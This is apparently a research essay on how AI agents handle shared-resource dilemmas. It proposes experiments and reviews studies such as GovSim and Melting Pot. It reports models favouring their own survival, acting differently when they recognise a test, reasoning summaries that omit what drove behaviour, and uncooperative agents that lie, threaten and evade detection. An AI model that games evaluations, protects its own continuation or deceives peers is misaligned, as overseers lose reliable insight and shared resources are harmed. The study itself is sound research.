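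Telling a language model the consequence of defecting also changes the wording of the task. One control is to give the same warning in a game where it is false. If the model holds back there too, it may be because it believes the warning or because of the warning's tone, so its restraint is little evidence that it responds to the real payoffs.

An agent can also defect because it expects others to cooperate. In the river game of OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues found notes in which agents that defected had seen others cleaning and concluded that the river would stay productive without their help. Telling an agent that its partners will cooperate should therefore increase restraint in some games and reduce it in others.

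### Diagnosing two cases

The best explanation for defection in the seven-player groups that Willis and colleagues trained on Commons Harvest is that harming others still increased an agent's own reward. The agents could harvest sparingly, since smaller groups sustained the apples, and the groups of seven recovered once their members shared enough of their reward.

Two other causes may have contributed. An agent among seven sees six others picking, which makes it harder to trace a bare patch to its own picking than when it plays alone. An experimenter could test this by making the damage immediate, using the known regrowth probabilities to subtract an agent's share of the lost future apples from its reward at the moment it picks. Expectations may also have mattered, since agents that began with a habit of picking sparingly needed slightly less reward sharing to cooperate, though they still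 needed some. Rewording the story does not apply to these agents, because they don't read one.

It is harder to tell why the models playing electricity households in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study overused energy when it was scarce. The prompt warned them of the damage, so they are unlikely to have been completely unaware of it, but it didn't state how much a household could safely take. The models didn't overuse energy when it was plentiful, but the prompt's wording could still be a cause, because the instruction to keep one's own supply running may have mattered only under scarcity. Their behavior when energy was plentiful also doesn't show that they were able to hold back, because they didn't need to then.

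The researchers calculated that selfish players would preserve the store if their discount factor was at least 0.94, so self-interest explains the depletion only if the households gave little weight to later rounds. When the households' demand was higher, all three models also drained a store that refilled quickly, which rules out slow replenishment as the explanation. Each household may also have expected the others to empty the store, since none could see what the others took.

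Three more runs would help narrow down the cause of the overuse. The first would give a single household a store a quarter of the size, which would remove any concern about what others might take. In the second, the prompt would state the safe amount, and in the third, it would show each household what the others had taken. More reasoning greatly reduced overuse by Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which suggests that poor planning was part of the problem for this model, though not necessarily for the other two.

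### From restraint to motive

If an agent refrains from harming others only when the damage would also affect it, the natural conclusion is that it is still acting in its own interest, but under better incentives. An agent that cared about the others would have a reason to refrain even if it lost nothing by harming them.

This inference requires some care, because a dying tree harms the other players too. Let *w* be the weight that an agent gives to the others' losses relative to its own. If it gains *g* by shooting, loses *L* itself and costs the others *H* in total, it shoots when

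g − L > w · H.

In the five-player orchard, a beam that doesn't kill a tree gives g = 3, L = 0 and H = 4, so any agent with *w* below 0.75 shoots. If the beam kills a tree, L is 2 and H is 12, and only agents with *w* below about 0.08 shoot. An agent that shoots only when no tree would die therefore has a weight between those values. It has some concern for others, since a purely selfish agent would shoot in both cases. In the three-player orchard, a purely selfish agent would also stop shooting when a tree would die, so the same change in behaviour isn't evidence of concern for others.

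A better experiment would keep the others' loss at 12 and vary only the shooter's own loss. The value of L at which the agent stops firing, L*, then gives its weight:

w = (3 − L*) / 12.

An agent that stops at 1.8 has a weight of 0.1, and one that stops at 3 is indifferent to the others. An agent that never fires, even at no loss to itself, has a weight of at least 0.25.

Public goods experiments often change the private and group incentives together. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, cooperated more when the fund multiplied contributions by a larger factor. A larger factor returns more to both the contributor and everyone else, so either self-interest or concern for others could explain the increase.

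Even the better experiment would overestimate the agent's concern for others if the agent held back to protect its reputation or avoid retaliation. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes ways to separate these self-interested reasons from concern for others. In its test, a model chooses between packages of tasks that pay credits to itself and to another model. Each model pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. In one condition the other model never learns of the decision, while in another future partners receive a record of it. If a model is more generous when future partners will receive a record, at least part of its generosity depends on how others may respond.

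Publicity made GPT-5.6 Sol value other models' credits more highly and give up more of the tasks it preferred. GLM 5.3 also became more generous towards models described as unlike itself. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner in both conditions, and Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to something other than expected benefits. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Claude Fable 5.1 was more willing to let that partner shut down.

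An agent's motives are hard to isolate from its choices, as one comparison shows. Perrault and Wilder described the other model as either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the agent, in otherwise identical text. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the agent cares about a model that seems close to itself, because the practical value of helping was the same in both cases. But since only one word differed, the wording itself could also have driven the choice.

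Another approach keeps the harmful act the same and changes its victim, as Rehm did with expulsion laws in his fishery game. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposal 85% of the time when the law expelled another agent and 3% of the time when it expelled Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models favoured their own survival over a peer's. This comparison separates self-preference from a general dislike of expulsion, although agents voted differently when a note specified their preferences.

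### What would count as spite?

In the formula above, an agent that keeps firing until its own loss reaches 4.2 apples has a weight of −0.1. It accepts a net loss of up to 1.2 apples to make the others lose 12. Spite here means accepting a loss to harm others, without expecting a later gain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists spite among "positional preferences", along with a preference for ending up better off than others.

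An agent whose attack leaves it worse off may be acting out of spite, but it may also have overlooked the damage or be punishing a rival to deter later attacks. Borah's "kings" often ended up with fewer points because they emptied the pool, but they gained points when they took everything, so short-sighted greed is enough to explain their behavior.

An experimenter could test for spite by offering a shot at the last step of the game, when no apples remain to be won and nobody can retaliate. The shot would take a tenth of an apple from the shooter and four from the victim, and the agent would know both figures. A spiteful agent might fire, but so might one that only wants to be ahead. To tell them apart, the experimenter could offer a button that takes the same number of apples from everyone, including the agent that presses it. A sufficiently spiteful agent would press it, while one that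 only wants to be ahead has no reason to, since the differences between players stay the same.

### Does the wording decide the outcome?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, doubts that classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma can show how advanced agents will behave. It argues that current language models react strongly to wording unrelated to the payoffs, know these games from their training data, and pursue goals too weakly for "defection" to indicate strategic intent. It also considers the games too simple and points out that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

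Strong evidence supports the objection about wording. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose between two options. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. Wang and Zhang told the models outright in one version that choosing A guarantees survival, and in the other that everyone survives if most choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. But with the second wording they had to infer that A is safe, and they had to answer with a single letter, so some of the difference may come from models that missed the implication.

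Even the layout of a prompt can change how often an agent cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma that they were strategic and wanted the highest payoff, and presented this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another leading model's by only 1 point. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling all the payoffs in a game, which leaves the incentives the same, changed cooperation rates by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising them in some models and lowering them in others.

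Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, found a similar problem in a game with a shared resource. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. The group does best if each takes about 11.5, but selfish players who respond optimally to one another take 18.4 each. The prompt included a pre-filled number that the model could change. On average across seven models, pre-filling any of the six numbers tested made the models more likely to choose it, even 26, which serves neither self-interest nor the group's interest. Models followed the number less when invited to "select whatever number you prefer". Montero-Porras and colleagues turned reasoning off for the GPT models, so those models might follow the default less if they could reason first. Still, an experimenter who saw only the final choice could mistake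 following the default for selfishness.

Other results show that wording doesn't fully explain how models behave. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote their public goods game as a story about a community project. With the story, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94.0% of its tokens, up from 93.5%. The rate of free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, but the two models still behaved very differently. Huynh and colleagues reworded their game about collective risk in two ways, and four of the five models contributed almost the same amounts as before. Grok 4.20's average contribution fell from 35.1 to 20.6 units under one of the rewordings.

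A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's general tendencies. Testing several wordings and reporting the range of results, including cases where the original result disappears, gives better evidence. Comparisons that keep the wording fixed and change only the payoffs are more reliable, as in the electricity study, which varied only the speed of replenishment. Even then, the effect of the payoffs may differ under another wording.

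### Familiar games and weak goals

A model trained on text about Hardin's pasture may act out that story. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a possible example. The researchers told Claude agents that a shared stock was a commons under threat, but their software always granted requests in full and never let the stock collapse. The agents took very little, even at the expense of their own solvency. The paper treats this result as suggestive rather than as a test, since there was no actual dilemma. An agent that simply believed the description would also have taken little, though it would have been less likely to neglect its own solvency unless it cared about the group.

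The best reply to the objection that models may already know these games is to use games whose answers no model can have memorised. Most teams in OpenSocialJax stripped the orchard early even though its hidden rules were new to them, so models can overuse a resource without having memorised a solution. They may still recognise the general type of game and bring expectations from it.

A second approach is to change a familiar game so that the usual answer becomes wrong, as in the zero-risk version of the collective-risk game. Most models kept paying in that version, which supports the objection but also shows that a well-chosen variation can expose a habit.

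Some evidence from 2026 models also supports the objection about weak goals. Huynh and colleagues had each of five models play alongside five scripted partners and calculated the best possible play in advance. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best play was the equal share that they tended to pay anyway. In some games, the partners' payments alone met the target. After its group had reached the target, Grok 4.20 paid another 16.2 units on average and Qwen3-235B another 8.1, which helped nobody. The prompt did not show the running total, so the models may have failed to add up the payments.

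The same models did react to their partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments. The level of risk explained at most 5%, including its combined effect with partner type. For a player that always chose the best response, it would have explained half. If such a model pays little, it may be responding more to what the others paid than to the level of risk.

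Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each provider, choosing models that could plausibly be used to run many agents, so their results may not apply to the most capable models. Claude Opus 5.5's agents in OpenSocialJax spared apples at first, but stopped sparing them after noting that others were taking them, which looks more like a strategic choice. But an agent's notes don't always reliably reflect its reasons. When Perrault and Wilder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions with summaries of its reasoning, several changes in its behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries.

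Telling an agent about its partners also has unpredictable effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game, with 10 points to divide each round. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if the prompt falsely said that its partner was also GPT-4o. The difference shrank to about 0.5 points when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons. A test that changes an agent's expectations therefore needs several wordings too.

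The Cooperative AI Foundation supports using simulated games, but recommends first measuring separate properties, such as how much an agent discounts later rewards, and then using games to check whether these properties predict how groups behave. For the electricity households, an independent measure of how much each model discounts later losses could support or weaken the explanation based on short-sightedness. This would work only if the property stayed reasonably stable from one prompt to another.

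### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the testers want. Perrault and Wilder searched 400 responses from each model for explicit references to a test or simulation. They found them in 19% of GLM 5.3's responses in the basic condition, 4% of Claude Fable 5.1's, and only four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 400 responses across all conditions.

These figures are minimum estimates. In a third condition, the prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation, yet only 46% of GLM 5.3's responses and 29% of Claude Fable 5.1's mentioned it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also treats such statements as a lower bound. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

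That result suggests that models behave better when they recognise a test, and that restraint in an obvious simulation may be misleading. In a game, however, recognising the test could make models behave worse, because they may see nothing wrong with playing to win when nobody is really harmed. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation scored by average credits, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative. The prompt included both the evaluation and the scoring measure, so either could have caused the change. An experimenter could separate them by mentioning only the evaluation in one version and only the score in another.

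Perrault and Wilder warn against dismissing behaviour as "not real" because a model inferred what the situation called for. Language models make such inferences all the time, including when their actions have real effects. But an agent may infer something different from a real fishery than from a fictional one. Perrault and Wilder therefore call for research on when results from simple simulations predict behaviour in more realistic settings.

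## Does restraint last when the damage no longer comes back?

In the three-player orchard, a shot that kills a tree leaves the shooter a third of an apple worse off, so a selfish agent learns not to shoot. If the designer then makes the trees immune to the beam, a shot gains the shooter 3 apples. Whether the agent starts shooting depends on whether it is still learning.

If training has stopped, the policy is fixed, so the agent keeps holding its fire. If training continues, an agent that maximises only its own reward should lose its restraint. It will sometimes fire by chance while exploring, and it will gradually learn to shoot because each hit earns it extra apples.

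An agent could take a long time to learn that shooting rivals now increases its reward. If it takes a random action once in 100 steps, firing is one of eight actions, and a rival stands in the line of fire one step in fifty, it hits a rival by accident about once in 40,000 steps, or once in 40 episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent that has stopped exploring may never learn this. Restraint that lasts through further training is therefore weak evidence of concern for others unless the agent has fired often enough to learn the new rules.

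### A test in four stages

An experimenter could test the prediction as follows:

1. Train agents in an orchard where the beam kills trees, with few enough players that shooting lowers the shooter's return.
2. Freeze their policies and measure how often they fire when they play with strangers.
3. Keep the policies frozen, make the trees immune without changing how they look, and measure again.
4. Resume training with the immune trees and track the rate of firing.

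A comparison group trained with immune trees from the start would show how often a selfish agent fires when its shots can't damage the trees. The table gives the expected results for three kinds of agent, none of which fired in the first stage. The third kind counts others' losses in its own reward, at a weight above the 0.75 needed to deter it from firing when the trees are immune.

| Agent | Frozen, trees immune | Trained further, trees immune |
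|---|---|---|
| Selfish, still exploring | holds its fire | starts shooting |
| Selfish, no longer exploring | holds its fire | holds its fire |
| Counts others' losses | holds its fire | holds its fire |

An experimenter can't tell these agents apart by freezing their policies, and training them further distinguishes only the first from the other two. To distinguish the other two from each other, the experimenter could make the agents fire a few hundred times during training and then let them choose again.

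None of the experiments below goes through all four stages. The closest evidence on the last stage comes from Willis and colleagues, who kept training Commons Harvest groups as players joined. The groups spared the apples with four players but stripped the map with five. Each agent still bore some of the damage, though a smaller share, and crowding may have contributed. Still, the agents lost their restraint with further training, as predicted.

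### Frozen agents among strangers

The Melting Pot collections cover the second stage. Researchers train a group of agents together, freeze them and put them into the same game with players they did not train with. The tested agents are the majority in *resident* scenarios and the minority in *visitor* scenarios. The 2021 edition also has *universalisation* scenarios, where copies of a single trained agent fill every place. In Clean Up, an agent that relies on others to clean would run out of apples in such a scenario, because none of its copies would clean either.

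*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* compares three learning methods, each with a selfish version trained on the agent's own reward and a "prosocial" version trained on the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt and one other coordination game, two of the three prosocial methods matched their selfish counterparts during training, but when paired with unfamiliar agents they scored little better than random play. According to the paper, these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

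If that explanation is right, the low scores are evidence that cooperation lasted. The agents went on cooperating with players who gave them nothing in return, because a frozen policy cannot learn to stop. The strangers usually earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. In Clean Up, only the prosocial versions did significantly better than random play.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, prosocial agents again did worse on average, but they did best in several games, including Stag Hunt and two of the three Commons Harvest maps. This reversed the first edition's result for Stag Hunt. The second edition used retuned agents and more scenarios, so the outcome of any one game may depend heavily on such details.

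These tests change the other agents but keep the rules the same. An agent that overpicks still loses later apples, so its restraint may still benefit it. The main score is the agents' average return, which can fall because they are either too generous or too greedy. The same agents also can't be tested in a new game, because each game has its own observations and actions. Language models can play a new game because they read the rules as text.

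### When a selfish agent joins the group

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable routine in GovSim, then added a newcomer. The newcomer knew nothing of the group's history and was told to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. Across five runs of each of three scenarios, the number of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 8 (53.3%) to 5 (33.3%), and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. The difference of three runs could be chance. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others discussed the limit with it.

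Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one of four GovSim agents uncooperative from the start. They defined six strategies, including greed (taking more than a fair share, often while speaking politely), lying about intentions, threats and panic buying. For each strategy, a language model wrote several plans covering the whole game. The software discarded plans that broke the rules or didn't fit the strategy, and scored the rest on fit, profit, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect. It then revised the highest-scoring plan after every round. The table shows how long the resource lasted, averaged over all six strategies. The figures in brackets are the percentage of runs in which it lasted all 12 rounds.

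| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 rounds (100%) | 6.0 rounds (20%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 5.2 (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 (80%) | 3.5 (0%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 (20%) | 2.0 (0%) |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 (33%) | 4.6 (20%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's abstract describes them as perfectly stable without that qualification. Agents that were greedy or grabbed resources before others could emptied the pool fastest, and agents that lied took longer. An agent that only punished overuse did the least damage, because it didn't act until someone else had taken too much. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tried two methods of detecting uncooperative agents, and both missed the subtler strategies.

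A resource can collapse like this even when the other members keep their restraint. Under GovSim's doubling rule, if three agents take 10 tons each per month and a fourth takes 25, a full lake falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and runs out in the fourth month. The three never raise their catch above 10 tons each, which was sustainable when the lake was full. A test of whether restraint lasts has to compare the original members' catches before and after the selfish agent acts. In the mixed OpenSocialJax orchard, Claude Opus 5.5's agent did stop sparing apples once others were taking them.

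Cooperative agents can also lead others in their group to contribute more. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-14B to cooperate and mixing them with unmodified agents in a different public goods game from the one used in training. As the number of these "seed" agents rose from zero to four, the unmodified agents' contributions rose from 58.5 to 73.4. The first seed added 7.3 and the fourth only 1.6. The unmodified agents may simply have been responding to more generous partners, in which case their contributions could fall again once the seeds left.

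### Restraint trained into a language model

A designer can also train a language model to care about harm directly, without relying on a shared resource. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b, a small open model, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt never named the game and labelled the moves "action1" and "action2". It asked the model for the highest possible score, but the training reward could follow a different goal:

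- the *game* reward is the model's own points;
- the *deontological* reward takes away 3 if the model defects against an opponent that cooperated on the previous move, and is otherwise zero;
- the *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' points.

Against a tit-for-tat opponent, models trained on the game reward learned to defect, and those trained on the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate. Models trained on the deontological reward almost never broke their rule.

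After training, Tennant and colleagues stopped updating the models and tested them against an opponent that moved at random. The models no longer received any reward, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma each defection would have gained them a point. The deontological models still almost never defected after the opponent cooperated. This resembles the third stage of the orchard test, because the trained behaviour remained after the incentive for restraint was gone.

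The researchers did not run the fourth stage, in which models already trained on a moral reward would switch to game points. That would show how quickly the restraint wears off. In a further experiment, they made the opposite switch, from game points to one of the moral rewards, halfway through training, and the models partly unlearned their selfish strategy.

They also tested the models on four games not used in training: Stag Hunt, Chicken, and two other coordination games. The deontological models kept to their rule in all of them. The utilitarian models cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where defection gave the pair more points. Their training could not have taught them the difference between cooperating and maximising the joint score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, switching from defection to cooperation adds 2 to the joint score whatever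 the other player does, so a model earned the same reward for following either rule.

Some of what the models learned was tied to the labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed. The tests on new games used new labels, "action3" and "action4", but cooperation still had the lower number. A utilitarian model that had learned only to pick the lower number would have looked just as cooperative. Picking the lower number can't explain the behaviour of the deontological models, which mostly defected after the opponent had defected.

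*MoralReason* (2025) raises the broader objection that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model learned a general principle. *Pedagogical Games* partly answers this. A model fine-tuned only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. Training on repeated public goods games had this effect if their difficulty suited the model's ability, but training on two-player games of reciprocity did not. This may be because a player in a two-player game can do well just by responding to its partner's last move, whereas each choice in a public goods game affects the whole group, but the result does not establish this.

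Other researchers have trained models on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that a small set of examples was enough to shift GPT-4o towards selfish or moral play, although both versions sometimes chose moves that did not fit their stated beliefs. The "rational" version, trained on examples from a purely selfish formula, still offered equal splits in a bargaining game where the other side could refuse. An agent can therefore make a fair offer because it expects to lose by making an unfair one.

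*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes models trained on a collective reward, contains the clearest sign that cooperation can depend on consequences. The researchers tested a small version, saved at several points during training, on a public goods game it had not been trained on. Without punishment, the average contribution, as a share of what players had, was 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When players could punish one another, it stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. At step 150, the same model gave about three times as much when free-riding could be punished.

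Every saved version began the unpunished game generously, but contributions then fell. From training step 150 onward, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. The players may have been reacting to one another's falling contributions or to the approaching end of the game. More training on a collective reward did not steadily increase giving, and a tester who looked only at step 100 would have been too optimistic.

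### A shared pool of API credits

Companies now run language-model agents that share services, and each call to a service may use up prepaid credits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits each day. Every agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task. The pool runs out well before the daily reset, and all the tasks stall, including those of agents that used little. The framework supports this case with simulations such as GovSim, not with an observed incident.

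An example shows how the pool differs from an orchard. Suppose five agents share 1,000 credits and each spends 200 a day at a steady rate, so the pool lasts exactly 24 hours. If one agent instead spends at a rate of 250 a day, the pool runs out about 69 minutes early. That agent gets to spend 238 credits and the others about 190 each, so it gains 38 and the other four together lose 38.

The extra use moves credits from one agent to another without destroying any, and the next day's pool is as large as before. Concern for future supply therefore gives an agent no reason to hold back today, however high its discount factor. The group loses only if the calls that the other agents missed were worth more than the extra calls. Credits left over at the reset may be worth nothing, so heavy use in the last hour can be harmless. In the orchard, a dead tree reduces every later harvest. The shared reservoir,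 another of the framework's examples, is closer to the orchard because water taken now can leave less for later.

If one organisation owns all the agents, it bears the whole loss from stalled tasks and can impose limits by itself. If several organisations share the pool, each bears only part of the loss. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint then fails, because less careful agents quickly take more from the pool than the agents of an organisation that holds back. They recommend limits that apply to everyone.

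The agent may never see the damage. It may finish its work before the pool runs out, or get only an error message that doesn't show who used the credits. Displaying the balance might help, but it did not stop the electricity households studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues from draining their shared store under scarcity, even though they were also told in their prompt that what one household drew was not available to the others. They could not see the highest rate of use that the store could sustain, which may be the more useful figure to display.

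Even an agent that sees the damage may not learn from it. During a task, it can read the error and space out its remaining calls. Once the task ends, a language model keeps nothing from the experience unless the system saves notes or somebody changes the model's instructions or retrains it. Reid and colleagues write that an agent faces "no real consequences" for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. The trained agents in the orchard learned restraint because lower returns led to changes in their policy, and that mechanism is then missing.

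Retraining could make defection more common. If a developer rewarded agents for tasks completed, the agent that took 238 credits would probably score better than the ones left with 190, and training would favour its behaviour. Operators who keep whichever agent finishes the most work would select for the same behaviour.

A simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) can be used to test how much agents' restraint depends on their instructions. In each round, five agents ask for between 2 and 8 units of computing power, and the system slows down if the total exceeds its capacity. One prompt puts the agent's own task first and staying within capacity second. Another reverses the order, and a third gives both goals without ranking them. If agents overuse the system under the first prompt but not the second, the cause is evidently their priorities rather than an inability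 to judge a safe amount.

The framework's remedies for shared resources include usage limits, prices, rationing and automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high. If each agent had a separate quota of 200 credits, its overuse would harm only itself, much as a lone picker's does in Commons Harvest. But separate quotas would waste credits whenever one agent needed 300 and another only 100, and prices could avoid that waste. Quotas and prices also require a record of which agent made each call, and that record is missing if several agents log in with the same credentials. Reid and colleagues identify this gap elsewhere in the framework.

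They also advise keeping the trigger for automatic slowdowns secret, so that agents cannot game it. Uncertainty about the limit may also deter overuse, as in the orchard with a fatal threshold. But an agent that doesn't know how close the limit is can't judge how much restraint is enough.
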